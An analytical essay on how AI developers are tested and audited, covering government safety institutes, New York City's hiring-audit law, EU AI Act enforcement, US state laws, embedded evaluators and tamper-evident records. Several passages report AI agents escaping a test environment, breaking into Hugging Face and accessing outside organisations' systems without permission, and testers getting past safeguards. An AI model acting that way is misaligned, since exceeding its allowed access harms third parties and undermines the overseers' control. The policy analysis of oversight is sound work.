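The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the models' developers. Leading companies promised the UK institute access in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US center in August 2024. Both government bodies were then called AI Safety Institutes.

The companies themselves have published the best-documented results. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the American testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led it to change its filters and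 how it enforced its rules. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had got past its filters for dangerous requests, and that one finding led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

These are changes in conduct, not just disclosure. But most of the details come only from the companies, which did not have to list any problems they left unfixed.

The companies also made the repairs in response to what the testers found, not in anticipation of a test. In Telle's Norwegian study, importers likewise improved much more after an audit than after a letter threatening one. AI companies might strengthen their safeguards before an expected government test, but nobody has measured this.

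The companies helped the testers a lot, explaining how their safeguards worked and supplying versions of some models with safeguards removed. They might have been less forthcoming if a bad result could have led to a fine. The American agreements weren't public when *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) examined them, and the announcement mentioned no consequences for a company that ignored the results. That makes the arrangement closer to free security testing than to the inspections in Kilgour and Brams's model.

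### Access that came late or not at all

If testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid a test's findings by declining the test. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the UK institute access to models, according to Haven. OpenAI had shared models after release, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

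Some of the difficulty is practical. The company must protect an unreleased model while outsiders use it, and it must know how long the tests will take so it can plan the release. Announced dates help both the company and the testers, who need time with the finished model.

As of May 2026, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model that had caused alarm about cyberattacks, without getting access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the UK institute had already tested the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. A spokesman wouldn't say whether the Commission had formally requested access to Mythos, so we don't know whether Anthropic refused access.

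Voluntary access also makes the record of government testing hard to interpret. Testers see only the models that companies agree to show them, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to delay granting access. Government testing could therefore lead to many successful repairs even if the worst problems in the industry never reached a tester.

### New York City's audit law

New York City made audits compulsory but did little to check that employers carried them out. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to commission a yearly independent audit that checks for differences by sex and race or ethnicity, publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

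Employers had plenty of warning about the law. The city passed it in late 2021, delayed it twice and issued the final rules in April 2023. It also announced penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day for violations. But the city department that enforces the law had no special powers to look for violations and relied on complaints.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

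The study doesn't claim that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have posted an audit somewhere hard to find or sent notices by email, which the law allows. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell from a missing document whether the employer had a duty to publish it.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies rank applicants with identical software, a company that gives the ranking 60% of the weight in its decision needs an audit, but one that gives it 30% and an interview 70% doesn't. An applicant can't see the difference, and the second company could have chosen its weights to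 avoid the audit.

Publishing an audit can be riskier for an employer than skipping it. The audit reports an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach 0.8, but a company that publishes a lower ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence against it. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

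Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private; the published audits would look the same either way.

The law probably caused most of the 18 employers to publish their audits, since they had little other reason to. It's much harder to tell whether it reduced discrimination, because the law doesn't require employers to fix a biased tool and nobody has comparable results from before it took effect. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, adds that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits, so pressure from applicants is unlikely to replace enforcement by the regulator.

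### What the city's reviewers missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed companies.

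The city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, a vendor's website. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

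If all 17 were real violations, the department had at most about a 6% chance of detecting a violation. In the earlier inspection game, an inspector with that detection rate who checked every employer would deter violations only if the penalty was at least 16 times what the employer gained. The department didn't check every employer, so the penalty would have to be even larger. But some of the 17 may not have been violations, because the comptroller's staff also had to work out which employers the law covered.

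The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Researchers could repeat the 2024 search to see whether more employers now publish audits. An increase would be decent evidence that enforcement matters, because the legal duty hasn't changed.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

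The EU has much stronger powers than New York City. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. All these developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of these duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026.

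Since then, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask developers for documents and other information. If the answers aren't sufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, or for failing to provide information or access.

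The Commission can also keep a model off the market. A spokesman said in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing European sales for a few months could cost a large developer far more than a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to access source code, model weights and the computers that run the model, and their access can match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months.

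### How much notice a provider gets

Companies get notice of an EU evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access must state its purpose and reasons, set a period for providing access and mention the possible fines. Each request sets its own period, whereas nuclear safeguards have standard notice periods of 24 hours or one week. A company will often have more warning than the request gives, since it will already have answered questions about the same subject.

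| What an inspector can reveal | Does the provider know it under the EU rules? |
|---|---|
| How often it inspects | No, the rules don't set a rate |
| The date | Roughly, because the decision sets a deadline for access |
| The target | Yes, the decision specifies the model and the kind of access |
| The test | It knows the purpose, but the Commission can hide the details |
| The consequence | It knows the maximum fine, but not what the Commission would impose |

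A provider can't tell whether the chance of an evaluation this year is 5% or 80%, but once the Commission picks a model, the provider has some time to prepare. According to the inspection games, an inspector with enough resources should do almost the reverse, announcing the rate and keeping the date and target secret.

Advance notice would do little harm to a test of what a particular set of model weights can do, because the developer can't easily change the weights without creating a different model, and the Commission can specify which version it wants. Notice would do more harm to a check on who can access the weights or whether staff follow the company's testing procedures.

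Under the implementing rules, the Commission can keep its test questions secret by requiring the developer to disable logs that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the developer could read the evaluators' prompts and train its next model to handle them.

A company also gets at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. This gives the company a fair hearing without helping it hide anything, because the evaluation has already happened. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

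Some national regulators in the EU can inspect without warning. A law that Italy published in October 2026 gives this power to its National Cybersecurity Agency, according to Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026), a law-firm newsletter. The newsletter says that outdated local records tend to determine the outcome of such inspections, rather than policies approved by headquarters. However, national authorities mostly oversee products that use AI, while the AI Office handles general-purpose models.

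### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then.) In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, testing by outside experts and how they monitored models after release.

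The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had known for at least a year when enforcement would start. Some may not be violating the rules, because models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But if many publish summaries in the next few months, that would suggest that a direct request can get companies to comply after a general deadline has failed to.

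The safety requests followed two incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations without permission.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later told Portuguese journalists that every company had answered the August questions. She said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and what the companies had changed (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações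 da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It's unclear whether the requests Euronews reported in October were part of the August round or a separate one.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the Commission, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This limits what the threat of a fine can achieve, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The threat can still persuade a company to report what it knows and perhaps to monitor its agents more closely.

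Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the Commission is wrong, a company could avoid the rules by keeping its riskiest models in testing longer, without making them safer.

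As of mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach of the AI Act or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In early December, its latest known step against developers of general-purpose models was still the November questions. It sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

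The new powers have got companies to answer questions, but nobody outside the Commission can tell how complete the answers are, and no public evidence shows that the questions made any model safer. An evaluation under Article 92 would be a better test of the system, but it would need specialist staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

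### State laws in the US

Three American states have set duties that start at different times, which might eventually help researchers distinguish their effects.

| Law | Starts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
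| **Illinois' audit requirement** | 2028 | Annual independent audits |

SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for each time a large developer violates its published framework. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. The EU's maximum penalty is at least 15 times that share of revenue.

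The first well-known allegation came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions, such as by deceiving them or sabotaging work. It alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

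OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously for long periods, and that its tests didn't suggest this model had that ability. OpenAI also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Before 2026, this dispute would have mattered much less, because breaking the framework would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI. The law let an outside group make a specific legal claim, and OpenAI had to explain how it interpreted its own rule. But outsiders couldn't resolve the disagreement from the framework alone, because they would need to know what OpenAI's staff understood the rule to mean before the release and whether the tests for autonomy were good enough.

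A law like this can also encourage companies to promise less. If a company may be fined for breaking a strict rule but not for having a lenient one, its lawyers will prefer the lenient one. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks as long as they publish the change and their reasons. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several developers have weakened their pledges to pause development, although competition would explain this at least as well as the law does.

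Much of SB 53's effect is also hidden from the public. Companies send incident reports to a state office, which is due to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

Illinois is the only one of the three that will require regular independent audits. New York City's experience suggests that the effect of this requirement will depend heavily on whether anyone checks that the audits happen and are done well. Illinois should at least find it easier than New York City to identify who needs an audit, because there are few large AI developers, whereas thousands of employers could be using hiring software in secret.

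### What companies changed before the deadlines

A company may comply with a law before it takes effect, so changes don't always coincide with the start date. In December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for it. The Future of Life Institute noted that several other large developers also updated their frameworks as deadlines approached. Some of these documents were written to satisfy the laws, which is fairly good evidence that the laws affected disclosure.

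About a year before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements. By signing, they committed to reduce risks, report incidents and correct problems, but we can't tell how much of this they were already doing.

It's even harder to link changes in conduct to a legal deadline. Anthropic disclosed the results of its review of 140,000 test runs on 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's enforcement powers began. It may have been preparing for enforcement, but it could well have done the same review without the AI Act, because OpenAI's incident had become public earlier that month and gave every developer an obvious reason to check its own tests.

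In October, after two months of enforcement, Virkkunen said that competition was so intense that companies didn't seem to be spending enough time and resources on testing their models (newmoney's *Η μάχη για την πρωτιά και ο κίνδυνος που ανησυχεί τις Βρυξέλλες*). This was her impression, not a measurement. To measure a change, the AI Office could use its existing power to ask each developer how many days it spent testing each model released since 2025, then check the answers against dated records.

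## What would make an announced inspection of an AI developer credible?

An inspection policy is hardest to stick to when it works, because the inspector has to keep carrying out inspections that find nothing. In an example from Lukyanov's *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2026), an inspector that considers only the current period has no reason to try hard once the chance of a violation falls below one in six. An announcement deters violations only if something keeps the inspector trying hard.

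### What a company learns when no audit comes

Lukyanov's paper is mainly about a different problem, which is that an inspector may want to keep its promise but be unable to. His model has two types of inspector. A *functioning* inspector chooses how hard to try, and trying harder makes an audit more likely. A *constrained* inspector audits at a low fixed rate because it lacks the means to do more. Even a functioning inspector that makes little effort audits more often than a constrained one. The company doesn't know which type it faces, but it can see whether an audit takes place.

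Suppose a constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods and a functioning one that tries hard audits in 80%, as in Lukyanov's example. The company starts out thinking that the two types are equally likely, so it expects an audit with a probability of 41%. An audit finds 90% of violations, and the penalty is four times the gain. A company that cares only about the current period will then comply if the chance of an audit is above 22%. Bayes' rule gives the following results if the functioning type always tries hard:

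| Periods in a row without an audit | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Chance of an audit next period |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 41% |
| **1** | 83% | 15% |
| **2** | 96% | 5% |

A single missed audit is enough to make violating worthwhile, because the company no longer expects the inspector to turn up. The inspector's real capacity hasn't changed, and it may be trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak deterrence a *capacity trap*.

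A company that cares about the future is more cautious, because in the model a detected violation ends the relationship and forfeits its future gains. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits still leads such a company to violate. But the run his proof requires can be extremely long. In the example, it's 61 periods if the company values each period half as much as the one before, and 575 if it values each period 90% as much. Compliance could break down much sooner, but the proof doesn't establish when.

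An audit that finds nothing can interrupt the process, because it shows that the inspector can carry one out. It also makes the company look more honest, which gives the inspector less reason to try hard next time.

An AI regulator should publish every audit it completes, including those that find no violation. If it publishes only violations, outsiders can't tell whether it did 50 clean audits or none. Lukyanov finds that, at the same average audit rate, a system with a better worst case and a lower peak sustains deterrence longer when audits are missed. For an AI inspector, this could mean guaranteeing a minimum number of staff before paying for occasional very large investigations.

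The model isn't based on data, and it doesn't fit a regulator that fines a company and returns the next year. But a few large AI developers could learn about an inspector's capacity faster than the company in the model, because they deal with the same small groups of evaluators and can see how many people those groups have.

### What happens after an inspector finds a violation

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the arms-control debate of his time paid too much attention to catching violators. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection may not deter a country unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. His 1961 article on the same problem was titled "After Detection—What?"

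Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, explains that Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. *Restorative* measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. They are a weak deterrent because a violator who is caught is no worse off than if it had never signed, and one who isn't caught gains. *Punitive* measures leave the violator worse off, but they also burden the country that imposes them. Iklé doubted that injured countries would accept that burden if they had other policies to protect, and he expected people around the world to forget the violation quickly.

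Making a developer run a safety test it skipped would be a restorative measure, like the warnings Norwegian importers got for a first violation. A government that relies on the developer's models may also hesitate to punish it, as the injured countries Iklé described might have.

Roberts adds a problem that Iklé didn't foresee. When the United States accused a country of cheating, its partners could find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish that country. AI companies and their critics already argue in a similar way over what a safety framework required, and an ambiguous inspection finding gives everyone a reason to delay acting.

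The White House accord sets no penalty, and the EU has yet to fine any developer under its AI Act. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court has yet to rule on these allegations. The lawsuit makes it more believable that serious incidents will have consequences, but it gives little indication of what would happen if an auditor found that a developer had skipped a test and nobody had been harmed.

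### A standard that the company can't rewrite

An inspector can't hold a company to a rule the company has dropped. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

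Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument, and it resembles Kaplow's theory that a country complies with a treaty only if it believes enough others are complying. The new policy also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which outsiders can check the company against.

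Critics saw the change as a retreat. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, ran its article under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Under the new condition, Anthropic does not have to pause when competitors are close behind, which is also when it has most reason to cut corners. The condition is also harder to audit. An inspector with access to the company's records could check whether required safeguards existed, but to judge whether Anthropic had a "significant lead", the inspector would need to know what its competitors had built and not yet released.

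Anthropic made the rewrite openly, and it may have been an honest response to a changed situation, but it still shows other companies that they can withdraw a promise before an inspector tests it. A developer could make its promises firmer by agreeing that any weaker rule will apply only to models it starts training at least six months after announcing the change. An auditor could then measure each model against a standard fixed before the developer knew how inconvenient it would be. The developer could withdraw this promise too, unless a law or contract prevented it.

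### The embedded evaluators' terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, who are outside assessors with continuing access to the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to do the same and said OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it was still working out the details of access and reporting.

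OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Their terms are more specific and considerably narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to undermine the company's control of them; six staff for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
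| **Transluce** | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception; six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

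Transluce's assessors will see much more than most outsiders have. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they can read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce says this isn't comparable to the access employees have. It can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to agree.

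Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to staff it hadn't approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries NPR's report, includes both sides' comments.

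The choice of what to assess matters more for compliance than the missing Slack messages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They mostly evaluate models and monitoring tools rather than audit the company. Apollo could find that a model tried to sabotage its own training, and Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests were poor, but neither is assigned to find out whether managers ignored the results. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer because it would include information about how test results affect decisions to release models.

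These projects do have more capacity than the evaluators' investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research initially had two days at OpenAI for that, and eventually spent six days there over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them, compared with 18 on-site days for the three investigators. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators described these difficulties themselves.)

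### Who pays and who edits the report

The evaluators depend on the companies in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter from evaluators saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desk space. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which might be a sign of independence.

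An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still need its goodwill. NPR reported METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free computing credits gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that their concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback and redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can take this concern into account because the evaluators disclosed it, but few companies would invite back an evaluator without it.

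Publication rights were in dispute through October. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

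The November agreements partly settled this for OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a large gap, because a company could move its riskiest work to those models. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report, so people with authority over the company will see any material withheld from the public.

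*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on AI would have come to about $10–50 million a year for each of the largest companies. The paper also proposes rotating assessors so that they don't become dependent on one client. It cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

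Under this plan, an evaluator that published an awkward finding wouldn't lose its income but could still lose its access, because the developer would decide what the evaluator could see next time. A fund would therefore work better alongside a law or contract that gave the chosen evaluator a right of entry.

### The dismissed OpenAI employees

Evaluators often need employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing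 that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something useful. But even if OpenAI acted properly, the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because they can't be sure what the company allows them to say.

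Apollo's agreements with OpenAI do little to reassure employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These rules protect trade secrets and prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, but an employee who wants to report a manager has no private way to do it through Apollo.

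### Does living on site remove the problem of notice?

An evaluator who is always in the building doesn't need to announce a visit, and staff can't prepare for a particular day if she might open any file on any day. Her presence would help most with what an earlier section called adjustable behaviour, such as how carefully staff read test results.

OpenAI's pilots don't yet work like this. They last weeks or months, their subjects are public, and OpenAI knows when the Transluce and Apollo teams are due to leave. If nobody replaces them, the company will then be in the position of von Stengel's inspectee after the inspections have run out. When an evaluator has to ask permission to see another set of records, the company learns from the request what she is about to examine.

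Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have stronger rights. Federal regulations require a plant to give them the same immediate access as its regular employees, which is what Altman promised. The plant must not tell its staff that an inspector has arrived unless she asks it to. The regulations also forbid plants from punishing workers for reporting safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission recovers most of its budget through industry fees, but a plant can't choose its inspectors, and the commission normally reassigns them after seven years at most.

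Even these inspectors can miss a lot. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over years while resident inspectors were on site. The commission's inspector general later found that the commission had let the plant delay a shutdown for safety checks, largely to reduce the owner's costs. The plant wasn't paying these officials to go easy on it, so independent funding alone doesn't prevent such deference.

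Bank supervision has had a similar problem. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had missed the build-up to the financial crisis. His report described supervisors who deferred to the banks they worked in. One person he interviewed had seen this "capture" begin within three weeks of starting the job.

Resident inspectors partly solve the problem of advance notice, but they depend on good relations with the staff they inspect. AI developers could reduce both problems by combining residents with occasional visits from a separate team that doesn't have to work with those staff every day. The visitors could also check a sample of the residents' work.

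### Records that a company can't quietly change

An inspector can safely give notice if the evidence will still be there when she arrives. Uranium particles have survived the demolition and renovation of buildings, but a company can delete or edit a computer file without leaving a trace that an inspector could find. AI developers would therefore have to preserve their records deliberately.

One way for a developer to show that it hasn't altered its test results since recording them is to use a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one word of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the hash. The developer could send an outside body a hash of each day's results that evening without revealing any trade secrets. If an auditor asked for the results six months later, she could recalculate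 the hash and check whether it matched.

In the earlier example, notice raised the inspection rate needed for deterrence from 50% to 83%. Sealed records that preserved all the evidence would bring that rate back to 50%, however much notice the inspector gave.

A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the developer hashed it. The developer could have hashed false results, or left out a test that went badly. Numbering every test in advance would help with omissions, because the auditor could ask about any missing number.

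Auditors can also use records of computing use to check completeness, since a large training run needs many chips for a long time. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If its sealed records account for only 60 million, an auditor would want to know what happened to the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle, serving routine customer traffic, or training a model that the developer never reported.

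In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips used for AI should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. The developer would keep a record of each training run, detailed enough for an inspector to verify. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that each saved fingerprint came from a declared training run. They would also need to track who buys the chips, because a developer could otherwise train a secret model on hardware the inspectors didn't know about.

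This is much more demanding than sending hashes to an outside body, because it needs chips with suitable firmware and governments willing to track the chips. It would also reveal little about a company's decisions. The fingerprints could show that a developer trained a model, but not that a manager had read a worrying test result the week before and carried on. An auditor would need emails, messages and approval records to establish that, but OpenAI's embedded assessors can't read its Slack.

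Ordinary sealed logs would have helped with the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they themselves noticed gaps in the data. With a sealed and numbered index, they could have given OpenAI a list of the missing transcripts on the first day.
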